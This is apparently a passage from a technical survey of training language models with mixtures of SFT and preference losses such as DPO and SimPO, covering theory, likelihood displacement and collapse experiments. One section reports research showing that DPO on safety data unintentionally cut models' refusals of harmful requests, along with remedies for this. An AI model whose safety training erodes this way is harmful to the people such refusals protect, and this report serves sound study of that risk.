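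Even a small SFT term removes this freedom. Both losses are zero at (1, 0, 0), and the SFT loss is zero nowhere else, so this point is the only minimizer of every mixture with ω above 0. If training reached the exact minimum, a sweep on these data would show a jump just above ω = 0 and no change after that. A gradual change requires either conflicting labels or training that stops early.

Yin and colleagues also propose a mixture whose weight changes during training. The weight on the DPO loss equals the typical per-token probability of the chosen answer, so training begins close to SFT and moves towards DPO as the model learns that answer. This schedule works against the drift towards imitation that occurs with a fixed weight.

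### Learning from noisy successes

Sarangi and Sinha analysed data with conflicting labels. The starting model answers each prompt many times, and each attempt succeeds or fails. The same answer may succeed on one attempt and fail on another, much as two raters may disagree about one reply, so each answer a has a success rate Q(a). A success and a failure form a preference pair. The aim is to raise the model's value V, the average success rate of its answers.

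SFT on the successes alone is known as success conditioning. Its exact solution follows from Bayes' rule. With π₀ for the starting model and V₀ for its value, the successful and failed answers have these distributions:

$$\pi_+(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)}{V_0}, \qquad \pi_-(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,(1-Q(a))}{1-V_0}$$

SFT reproduces π₊. For example, suppose three answers have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the most likely answer has the lowest success rate. The starting value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41. SFT on the successes changes the probabilities to 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39 and raises the value to 0.54.

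Sarangi and Sinha then combined this SFT loss, with weight λ, with a hinge loss on the pairs. When λ and the target margin γ are both large enough, the mixture has a simple exact solution. If every answer succeeds at least occasionally, it is:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \pi_+(a) + \frac{\pi_+(a) - \pi_-(a)}{\lambda}$$

With a large margin, every pair stays short of its target, so the hinge pushes with constant strength. The result is the SFT solution, moved further away from the failures. Substituting the formulas for π₊ and π₋ gives:

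$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \pi_0(a)\,\big[1 + c\,(Q(a) - V_0)\big], \qquad c = \frac{1}{V_0}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda(1-V_0)}\right)$$

SFT has the same form with c = 1/V₀, about 2.44 here. Both methods multiply each answer's probability by a factor that increases linearly with the answer's success rate. The mixture has a larger c, so it moves in the same direction as SFT but further. Setting λ to 2.65 makes c equal to 4. The table shows the path at γ = 2.77, which is large enough for the formula to hold in both mixed rows.

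| Training | ω | Answer probabilities | Value | χ² distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.41 | 0 |
| SFT on successes | 1 | 0.24, 0.37, 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Mixture, λ = 10 | 0.91 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Mixture, λ = 2.65 | 0.73 | 0.08, 0.41, 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Hinge loss alone, no reference model | 0 | 0.00, 0.06, 0.94 | 0.78 | 3.41 |

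The last column is the χ² divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the sum of (π(a) − π₀(a))²/π₀(a) over the answers. Sarangi and Sinha proved that each mixture covered by the formula has the highest value of any model whose χ² divergence from the starting model is no larger than the mixture's. Reinforcement learning researchers call maximizing value within such a limit a trust-region step. Sarangi and Sinha credit the corresponding result for SFT on successes to a 2026 paper by Daniel Russo.

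In this regime the preference loss changes only the length of the step. A sweep that compares models after equal training would show a benefit from the preference loss, but a comparison at equal χ² distance would show none, because the two models would be identical. More SFT can also lengthen the step. If the SFT model in the example generated new answers and were trained on the successful ones, its value would rise to 0.65, slightly above the mixture at λ = 2.65.

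When λ falls below about 1.78, the formula would give the worst answer a negative probability, so the last row of the table comes from minimising the hinge loss directly. That row has the highest value. The theorem compares mixtures only with SFT, so it does not imply that mixing is better than preference training alone, and in this example mixing is not better. Real training may behave differently. In the search-model experiments that accompany the theorems, the gains over SFT appeared at high values of ω.

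### When the mixture beats SFT

A mixture with a large enough λ and γ improves on SFT only if the answers that can succeed differ in how often they do. Sarangi and Sinha show that the gain in value is at least:

$$\frac{V_0}{\lambda(1-V_0)} \, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_+}(Q)$$

The last factor is the variance of the success rate among the answers that SFT would produce. A longer step can help only if some of those answers succeed more often than others, for example 80% of the time rather than 20%.

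An automatic checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer is the extreme case. Every answer then has a success rate of 0 or 1, and SFT moves all the probability to answers that pass. The value is already 1, so the preference term can't improve it. For mathematics and code with reliable tests, the conclusion that contrast is useless holds only for a model that has fully learned the successful answers to every prompt. Sarangi and Sinha say their analysis leaves open whether contrast helps real models on such tasks.

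The target margin must also be large enough. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4. Sometimes the worse answer succeeds and the better one fails, which produces a misleading pair. Once the gap in favour of the better answer reaches the target, the correct pairs no longer widen it, but the misleading pairs still narrow it. SFT on successes would widen the log-probability gap by ln(0.8/0.4), about 0.69. If the target is below 0.69, a mixture that measures changes from the starting model ends up with a lower value than SFT at every finite λ.

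### With and without a reference model

The hinge loss can compare the two answers' log-probabilities directly, as SLiC-HF does, or compare how much each log-probability has changed from the starting model, as DPO does. Sarangi and Sinha call the first version unweighted and the second reweighted. The table gives exact values for the same two answers, with a target margin of 1 and no SFT term in either preference loss.

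| Training | Value if the better answer starts at 0.9 | Value if the better answer starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| SFT on successes | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Unweighted preference loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reweighted preference loss | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The unweighted loss reaches its minimum when the gap between the two log-probabilities equals the target, wherever the model started. Here that gives the better answer a probability of 0.73, which is higher than a starting value of 0.1 but lower than one of 0.9. Adding an SFT term helps, but in the left-hand column it needs about 45% of the weight just to bring the probability back to its starting value.

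Minimizing the reweighted loss never leaves the model with a lower average success rate than it started with, whatever the values of λ and γ. This is because, at the minimum, the factor that multiplies an answer's original probability never decreases as the answer's success rate rises.

Which version is better depends on how the starting model ranks the answers. If it always gives better answers higher probabilities, the reweighted mixture has at least as high a value as the unweighted one at the same λ and γ. If it ranks the answers in reverse order, the inequality reverses. The theorem does not cover a starting model that ranks only some of the answers correctly, which must be the usual case for a prompt with thousands of possible answers.

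The theorems suggest that SimPO, which has no reference model, can help more than DPO when the starting model is badly wrong and can harm a good starting model more easily. They don't prove this, because neither method uses a hinge loss and SimPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length.

A model's value can also fall while it still ranks answers correctly. In the left-hand column, the unweighted loss lowers the better answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.73, but that answer is still the more probable one. Sarangi and Sinha prove that, with any positive SFT weight, the unweighted mixture never ranks a worse answer above a better one unless SFT on successes makes the same mistake. A test that checks only which of two answers is more probable under the model could therefore miss a decline in the quality of the answers the model writes.

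### Tasks with several steps

The comparison between mixtures and SFT applies when the model makes one decision. A chatbot's complete reply can count as one decision, but an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again makes several. Sarangi and Sinha constructed a multi-decision example in which SFT on successes beats the mixture at every finite λ and every margin.

In one version of it, the model can take a safe action that succeeds 90% of the time or move on to a second step. There, one action always succeeds and the other always fails, and the starting model picks the right one only 10% of the time, so moving on looks like a poor choice in the training data. But SFT on successes also corrects the second step, after which moving on always succeeds. With a large margin, the mixture corrects the second step too, but at the first step it shifts the model further away from moving on, which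 is now the better option. Both methods learn from the starting model's success rates, which training makes out of date, and the mixture, which moves the model further, relies on them more.

Some tasks also begin in another state, where only the immediate success rate matters. Sarangi and Sinha balanced the two states so that the mixture loses more in one than it gains in the other. The shortfall can be very small. At λ = 20 with a large margin, the mixture has a value of 0.8758 and SFT 0.8762. The example rules out a general guarantee for agents but doesn't show that mixtures do them much harm. In tasks with several steps, the reweighted loss still protects against falling below the starting value, but the rule for choosing between the reweighted and unweighted versions no longer holds.

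### The SFT term as a safeguard

In all of these results, the training data reveal the success rate of every answer. But a real preference dataset covers only a small share of the possible answers, so a model may move towards answers that look good only because nobody has rated anything like them. This problem is called overoptimization, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that an SFT term protects against it.

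They begin with a cautious training objective. An imaginary opponent chooses a reward function that fits the preference data reasonably well but is unfavourable to the model, and the model does the best it can against that choice:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) \Big\}$$

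The first expectation is the model's average reward and the second is the average reward of some baseline answers. L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is low when r agrees with the preference data, and α sets how much weight the opponent gives to hurting the model. Three steps turn this objective into a familiar loss:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum.
2. For each reward, insert the model that maximises it under the KL penalty. DPO's derivation begins with the same solution.
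3. Simplify. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes the DPO loss, and the bracket after α becomes β times the SFT loss on the baseline answers, plus a constant.

The result is DPO plus SFT with λ = αβ. The baseline answers can be the chosen answers in the dataset or answers from the initial model. For the cautious objective, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall against any comparison model shrinks as the dataset grows, provided that the data cover the kinds of answer the comparison model gives. They also explain that raising β in DPO can't replace SFT, because changing β rescales the gradient from each pair, while adding an SFT term changes its direction. Their three-answer example is much like the one from Yin and colleagues, except that the third answer is the worst, so the SFT term prevents a clear mistake.

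Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) object to the first of the three steps in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The swap is valid if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that a blend of any two candidates is also a candidate. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex set. Without convexity, the guarantee for the cautious objective does not carry over to DPO plus SFT.

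Huang and colleagues' counterexample has two candidate reward functions. For one prompt, a safe answer has a reward of 0.5, and the reference model gives it half the time. Two other answers are so rare that a dataset of n pairs has at least a 6% chance of containing neither. One candidate assigns the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the other candidate reverses these rewards. If both answers are missing from the data, the preference loss is the same for both candidates. The SFT loss is also the same, because the models that correspond to the candidates are identical except that the two rare answers are swapped. Their proof uses SFT on answers from the reference model, but the losses are also equal with SFT on the chosen answers, since neither rare answer is among them.

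DPO plus SFT can select only one of those two models, and increasing the SFT weight does not break the tie between them. If β is small and the tie goes the wrong way, the selected model gives the worthless answer at least half the time on that prompt. Its average reward is then at least 1/16 below that of a model that always gives the safe answer, however large n is. A larger β reduces this risk, but it also limits how well the model does on the other prompt in the example, and the shortfall then shrinks no faster than 1/log n. The cautious objective avoids the problem because its model does not have to match either candidate and can give the safe answer.

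Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which replaces the logarithm in DPO with a function that penalises large departures from the reference model more heavily. On the same example, χPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The objection is sound, and it removes the general guarantee for DPO plus SFT. It has much less bearing on ordinary use, because the counterexample has only two possible models, its rare answers become rarer as the dataset grows, and the proof resolves the tie in the least favourable way. In the three-answer example, any positive SFT weight stops probability from moving to an answer outside the data, but the two models in the counterexample agree on everything the data contain, so imitating the data can't distinguish between them.

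### Interpolating between the reference model and people's preferences

DPO also has an adjustable parameter, β. A large β keeps the model near the reference model, and a small β lets it follow preferences more closely. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, asked whether varying β produces the range of models one would want. Under their strong interpolation criterion, lowering β should move the model gradually from the reference model to one that reflects preferences in proportion. If people prefer answer A to answer B two-thirds of the time, the proportional model gives A twice the probability of B. A weaker criterion allows the model at the low end of β to put all the probability on the single most preferred answer.

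DPO meets only the weak criterion. With π* for the proportional model, its exact solution is:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi^*(a)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the proportional model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 1 the solution is 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. At β = 0.5 it is 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and as β approaches zero the probability of the first answer approaches 1. No value of β exactly reproduces the proportional model's probabilities.

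Hu and colleagues proved that the problem extends to a broad class of preference losses that compare how much two answers' probabilities have changed from a reference model. None of these losses can meet the strong criterion. They include DPO, IPO (identity preference optimization, which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error) and many of their variants. In a simulation with proportional probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and very weak regularisation, DPO and IPO converged on the first answer alone.

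The loss that they propose instead is a mixture of the kind this report is about:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is a preference loss without a reference model, similar to SimPO without the length correction or the target margin. The second is SFT on answers from the reference model. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the proportional model, and as λ grows it approaches the reference model, so this mixture meets the strong criterion. Most mixtures in practice use the chosen answers for SFT instead. At the likelihood end, a sweep over ω then starts from the distribution of chosen answers, which already leans towards what people prefer, rather than from the reference model.

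*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, shows a related weakness. When the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, any loss in the same broad class that improves the model where it is poor must also move it away from the ideal where it is good. DPO training can almost always reduce the loss by moving the model away from the reference, even where no change is needed.

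This is consistent with Sarangi and Sinha's proof that a reweighted loss never takes the model below its starting value, because the two results use different measures. A model that shifts probability from its second-best answer to its best one raises its average success rate but moves away from the proportional model. Which measure is appropriate depends on the behaviour. Concentrating on one answer is harmless when the prompt asks for a working program, but more worrying when people reasonably disagree about what a good answer is.

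### Exact minimisers and shared weights

Much of this theory describes the exact minimum of a loss, and ordinary training may stop well before it. The difference is especially large for DPO. Many public datasets have two answers per prompt and one label, so the recorded preference is always 100% to 0%. Hu and colleagues point out that the exact minimum of DPO on such data does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. The three-answer example shows the same thing, since the loss reaches zero for any β. If a real DPO model still resembles its reference model, it is because training stopped early or something else limited how far the weights could move.

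Such limits also weaken the link between DPO and RLHF, because DPO's derivation assumes that the model can produce any set of probabilities. In a small simulation, Hu and colleagues trained one model with DPO and another with RLHF on the true reward, and added the same penalty on the size of the model's outputs to both. Without the penalty the two models were almost identical, and they differed more as the penalty increased.

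Sarangi and Sinha's theorems also treat the model as a table in which each prompt has its own probabilities, so training on one prompt leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on one affects the others, and the network may be unable to represent the best solution for all of them at once. The theorems further assume unlimited data. Sarangi and Sinha state these limits but don't estimate how many samples or training steps a real model would need to come close to the predicted solution.

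## What happens to the probabilities of good and bad answers during training

Researchers can record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers during training to see how a real model moves towards the minimum of its loss and how far it gets, neither of which can be worked out from the exact minimum alone. Some also record the network's internal states. With DPO, both answers often become less probable during training.

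Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell, and the rejected answer's fell faster. When they added an SFT term with λ = 1, the chosen answer's probability rose towards 100% and the rejected answer's fell towards zero. Even with the SFT term, the model ended far from the reference model in KL divergence, as it did under DPO alone. A hundred passes over so little data is extreme, but ordinary runs show milder versions of both patterns.

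DPO can lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers, an effect called likelihood displacement. When the two answers are similar, an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. The loss still decreases as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

Cho and colleagues added the probabilities of the good and bad answers and found that the sum fell during DPO training. But a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so nearly all the probability lay outside the pair from the beginning. The fall matters mainly because similarly worded answers probably become less likely too, and the log doesn't show which answers replace them.

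### Which pairs cause displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement and gave the first full account of it in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when those answers are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one-word answers and a single prompt, which asked about a statement. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO to prefer one answer over another. With "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to "no" and to "No" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens from "No". The shift toward the opposite meaning was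 brief enough that measurements at fewer checkpoints could have missed it.

To explain the swing, Razin and colleagues looked at how a model turns text into probabilities. At each position, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, and multiplying that vector by the hidden state gives the token's score. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

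Suppose each vector is a single number, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −0.5. Moving the hidden state by −0.5 lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, so the margin grows by 0.25. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same thing can happen whenever the chosen and rejected tokens have much in common, because the subtraction removes what they share. Razin and colleagues also prove that with one-token answers and a fixed hidden state, the chosen token's probability never falls, so displacement depends on the shared hidden state moving.

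For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). With H_c for the sum of the hidden states along the chosen answer and H_r for the same sum along the rejected answer, it is:

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

The score is high when the two sums point in a similar direction and the rejected answer's sum is large. To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained a separate model with DPO on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen answers lost, though in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses. In many high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one.

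The loss, the starting model and the number of pairs were the same for every group, yet the probability of the chosen answers rose in some groups and fell in others. This is good evidence that the data caused the difference. The score is computed from the model's hidden states, so it depends on the model as well as the text, and a pair that causes displacement in one model may be harmless in another.

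### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for the same effect in safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests, each wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set. The researchers labeled refusals as preferred over compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

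DPO on these pairs reduced refusals on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. Training on only the pairs with two refusals, or only those with two compliant answers, also lowered the refusal rate.

They tried three remedies. The first was to add an SFT term, with λ tuned for the highest refusal rate. The second was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The third was to use human-labelled refusals and compliant answers from other models. The table shows the average change in the chosen answer's log-probability.

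| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals further, even though the chosen answers still lost probability. This is probably because most of the pairs left after filtering set a refusal against a compliant answer. If one refusal becomes less probable, the probability can move to other refusals. The chosen answer's log-probability is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the behaviour.

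The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the filtered model received far fewer updates. Filtering left only about 18 of some 370 pairs, and training made one pass over the data. Less training can't by itself explain a refusal rate above the starting level, but it might partly explain why the drop returned when the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. They also used the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, and a lower one might have done less damage.

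### Starting from a model that already imitates the chosen answers

Many pipelines run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the chosen answers must then lose probability. Their argument uses an identity that holds for any trained model π and reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

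The left side is the average change in log-probability over answers that the reference model would write. KL divergence is never negative, so this average change must be negative if the model changes at all. If SFT has taught the reference model to reproduce the distribution of chosen answers, the average log-probability of chosen answers must fall too.

Suppose a prompt has two equally common chosen answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the first log-probability rises by 0.59 and the second falls by 1.61. The average log-probability of the chosen answers therefore falls by 0.51, even though no probability has moved to a bad answer.

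In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues found the predicted pattern. When SFT came before DPO, both chosen and rejected answers became less probable during DPO. Without SFT, the average showed no clear trend, and the probability of the chosen answers stayed above its starting level.

The identity is correct, but "must" is too strong for an ordinary training run. SFT rarely reproduces the distribution of chosen answers exactly, and most datasets contain only one chosen answer per prompt, so a model can raise that answer's probability by memorising it. The argument also applies to any loss that moves the model away from a reference matching this distribution, so it doesn't identify a fault specific to DPO. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without earlier SFT, although when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability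 of "No" fell much less than it did after SFT, from 0.98 to 0.85. Two runs with the same loss and pairs can therefore differ because they started from different models.

### The disentanglement band

In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out when training lowers the probability of the rejected answer while preserving that of the chosen one. Their analysis covers any loss that depends on the two answers' log-probabilities, including mixtures with SFT.

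Let d_c be the strength with which the loss pushes the chosen answer up and d_r the strength with which it pushes the rejected answer down. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which give the directions in weight space that would raise each one fastest. A small step of gradient descent changes the log-probabilities at these rates:

$$\text{chosen: } d_c\|g_c\|^2 - d_r\,(g_c \cdot g_r), \qquad \text{rejected: } d_c\,(g_c \cdot g_r) - d_r\|g_r\|^2$$

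The first term for the chosen answer is the direct push upwards. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, and it is harmful when the gradients point in similar directions, as they usually do in fine-tuning. With ρ for the cosine of the angle between them, the chosen answer holds or rises and the rejected answer holds or falls when:

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

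Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If the ratio d_c/d_r is below the band, the probabilities of both answers fall, and if it is above the band, both rise. DPO pushes the good answer up as hard as it pushes the bad answer down, so its ratio is always 1. The table shows the effect of this ratio when ρ is 0.8.

| Size of the rejected answer's gradient relative to the chosen answer's | Band | Effect of a DPO step |
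|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.63 | Both rise |
| 1 | 0.80 to 1.25 | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
| 1.5 | 1.20 to 1.88 | Both fall |

Displacement under DPO therefore requires both that the two answers be similar and that the rejected answer's gradient be more than 1/ρ times as large as the chosen answer's. The CHES score is positive under the same condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. The size requirement helps explain why pairs with a long rejected answer cause so much displacement, since DPO sums log-probabilities over all tokens.

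An SFT term raises d_c, which can move the ratio into the band or above it. In the SimPO mixture whose gradient appeared earlier, with ω = 0.5, the ratio is about 1.8 early in training and more than 11 later. If the gradients are equally large and ρ is 0.8, both ratios are above the band, so the rejected answer becomes more probable along with the chosen one.

Chen and colleagues saw this in their logs for CPO, which includes an SFT term. Its ratio was often at or above the upper edge of the band, and both answers became more probable. The ratio for DIL-BCE, a loss that scores each answer separately against the reference model, mostly stayed inside the band. But DDRO, which also scores the answers separately, left the band on Pythia-2.8B, so separate scoring does not guarantee that the ratio stays inside it.

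At any one step, the loss sets the two strengths in the condition, while the pair and the current weights set the gradients. Over a whole run, the loss also affects the gradients, because the weights at step 1,000 depend partly on the loss used in the first 999 steps. CPO's gradients, for instance, became less similar than those of other losses, which widened its band. The formula leaves out the effect of other pairs in the batch and the way Adam rescales updates.

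Chen and colleagues built a correction that rescales the two pushes to keep their ratio in the middle of the band. It usually produced the intended pattern in the logs, but its effect on quality is harder to judge. On Mistral-7B, it raised the DPO model's average over six tests from 24.3 to 36.4. However, the uncorrected model scored 22.7% on a multiple-choice science test, about the same as random guessing, so that training run had evidently failed. For Mistral models that already worked, the averages changed by less than half a point. The correction appears to fix failed runs, but there is little evidence that staying in the band improves a model that already works.

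### A shift that ranking losses barely register

A model can also learn to rank answers almost perfectly while losing most of its ability to write coherent text. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on about 5,400 lists of four responses for a driving assistant, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. Their loss compares average log-probabilities per token and has no reference model, much like SimPO without its target margin. On 600 unseen lists, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. Yet 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, mostly repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

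Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the hidden states. They ran the trained and original models on the same text and averaged the difference between their hidden states over all positions. This average, the common-mode offset, was nearly the same for chosen and rejected answers. In four collapsed runs, adding it to the original model lowered both answers' average log-probability per token by 15 to 65, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that depends on the gap does little to restrain this shift. As the offset grows, it can create what they call a vocabulary well, where one token outscores everything the model would normally write.

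The interventions are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of its effect from the collapsed model's token scores reduced degenerate outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. The collapse appeared in 14 of 17 base models within six times the original training budget.

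Pure SFT on the chosen driving responses also produced a large shift, again almost identical for chosen and rejected answers, but no well. The ranking loss therefore does not create the shared shift. It seems to determine the shift's direction and size, though this control was a single run on one dataset.

Li and colleagues next compared losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They describe each loss by its demand, the lead per token at which its push falls to about 1% of what it was at zero lead. For a loss that uses per-token averages, the demand is about 5/β, plus γ/β if there is a target margin. DPO uses totals, so its demand is about 5/β divided by the answer's length. The last column shows how often a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for three times as much training.

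| Loss | Starting model | Demand | Degenerate outputs | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | Llama-2-7B base | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | Llama-2-7B base | 42 | 99%, 99% | 26%, 17% |
| SimPO | Llama-2-7B base | 2.4 | 0.7%, 28% | 7%, 6% |
| DPO | Llama-2-7B base | 0.3 | 3%, 1% | 68%, 66% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 1.3%, 0% | 63%, 34% |

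Adding a reference model did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's reference model is probably not what protects it. Li and colleagues attribute the protection to DPO's low demand. Low demand explains the single-token collapse well, but not all of the damage. After the shorter run, the base model trained with SimPO rarely produced repetitive outputs, but its outputs had become strings of unrelated words. The per-token loss caused similar damage with β at 10, where its demand is only 0.5.

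The starting model also matters. SimPO made the base model worse but improved the fine-tuned model, at least at first. DPO improved the base model without prior SFT, so the missing SFT stage cannot fully explain SimPO's failure. The two SimPO runs also differ in base model, learning rate and batch size, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen pairs best tended to write the worst answers. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and the reward model's preference was −0.78 (−0.79 with a second reward model). Much of this correlation reflects differences between losses, because five of the runs were SimPO runs with good rankings and poor answers, and three were DPO runs with the opposite pattern. The same conflict also appears within one loss. With three times the training, the ranking accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama-3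 model in the last row rose from 67% to 75%, while its win rate fell from 63% to 34%.

Adding a likelihood term improved the answers but only partly corrected the shift in probabilities. On UltraFeedback, adding SFT with λ = 1 to the per-token ranking loss raised the win rate from 25% to 64%. With β at 0.12, SFT supplied at least 89% of the upward push on the chosen answer, so this mixture was close to imitation. On the driving data, with three times the training, the same λ reduced degenerate outputs to 2%, but a single token still absorbed 71% of the probability lost by the model's usual tokens. This now happened at positions after the end of the answer, where the SFT term has no effect.

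### What can be attributed to the loss and to the pairs

The loss formula allows the probabilities of the good and bad answers to fall together, whatever the dataset. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the difference between DPO and the per-token ranking loss also comes from the loss, since both used the same pairs and base model. However, that difference includes the effect of β, because each loss ran at its own β setting.

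Whether preference training raises or lowers the probability of the chosen answers depends heavily on the preference pairs. Using DPO alone, Razin and colleagues could make that probability rise or fall by selecting different parts of UltraFeedback, and could make the probability of refusals rise or fall by filtering the safety data.

The disentanglement band implies that the effect of changing the loss depends on the preference pair. The same change in the balance between raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one can keep the chosen answer's probability from falling on one pair and increase the rejected answer's probability on another. Razin and colleagues' safety experiment comes close to measuring this dependence for refusals. They ran DPO on the original, filtered and human-labelled pairs, but added the SFT term only on the original ones. Adding it on the other two datasets,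 with the same learning rate and number of updates, would show how much its benefit depends on the pairs being too alike.

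## Experiments that sweep the mixing weight on chosen and rejected answers

Sarangi and Sinha came closest to running a full graded experiment. They began with a problem small enough to check against their theorems, in which a model sees a search query and picks one of 32 options, each with its own success rate. Researchers call a problem with one choice and one reward a contextual bandit. The queries were real, but Sarangi and Sinha made up the options and success rates, which let them control how well the starting model ranked the options. The five versions ranged from one where the model always gave better options higher probabilities to one where it ranked them in exactly the reverse order.

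They trained a small neural network on each version at ten values of ω from 0 to 1 and five target margins from 0.1 to 10, with a hinge loss as the preference term. As ω moved towards SFT, the average reward fell steadily at margins of 1 or more and rose at margins of 0.316 or less. In all five versions, pure preference training with the largest margin produced the highest reward, and no mixture beat both endpoints.

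A researcher who swept ω at only one margin could therefore have reported that imitation beats comparison, or the opposite, depending on the margin, even with the same data and model. The difference comes from misleading pairs, in which the worse option happened to succeed. With a margin of 0.1 and no reference model, the correct pairs stop counteracting the misleading ones once the chosen option is about 1.1 times as probable as the rejected one. With a margin of 10, they continue to counteract them until the ratio reaches about 22,000.

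The starting model's ranking mattered for a different choice, whether to include a reference model in the hinge loss. The loss with a reference model earned more reward than the loss without one when the starting model ranked the options correctly, and less when the ranking was reversed. Of 160 matched comparisons, 140 agreed with the theory's prediction and the other 20 were ties.

Sarangi and Sinha also measured how the benefit of the preference term shrinks as the weight λ on the likelihood term grows. In a linear model with a large margin, the gain over SFT was 0.000335 at λ = 8 and halved each time λ doubled, down to 0.000042 at λ = 64. Almost tripling the variance of the success rates also almost tripled the gain. Both results match the theory closely. The gains are tiny, partly because even λ = 8 puts 89% of the weight on the likelihood term.

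### Search results, where the best loss depends on the measure

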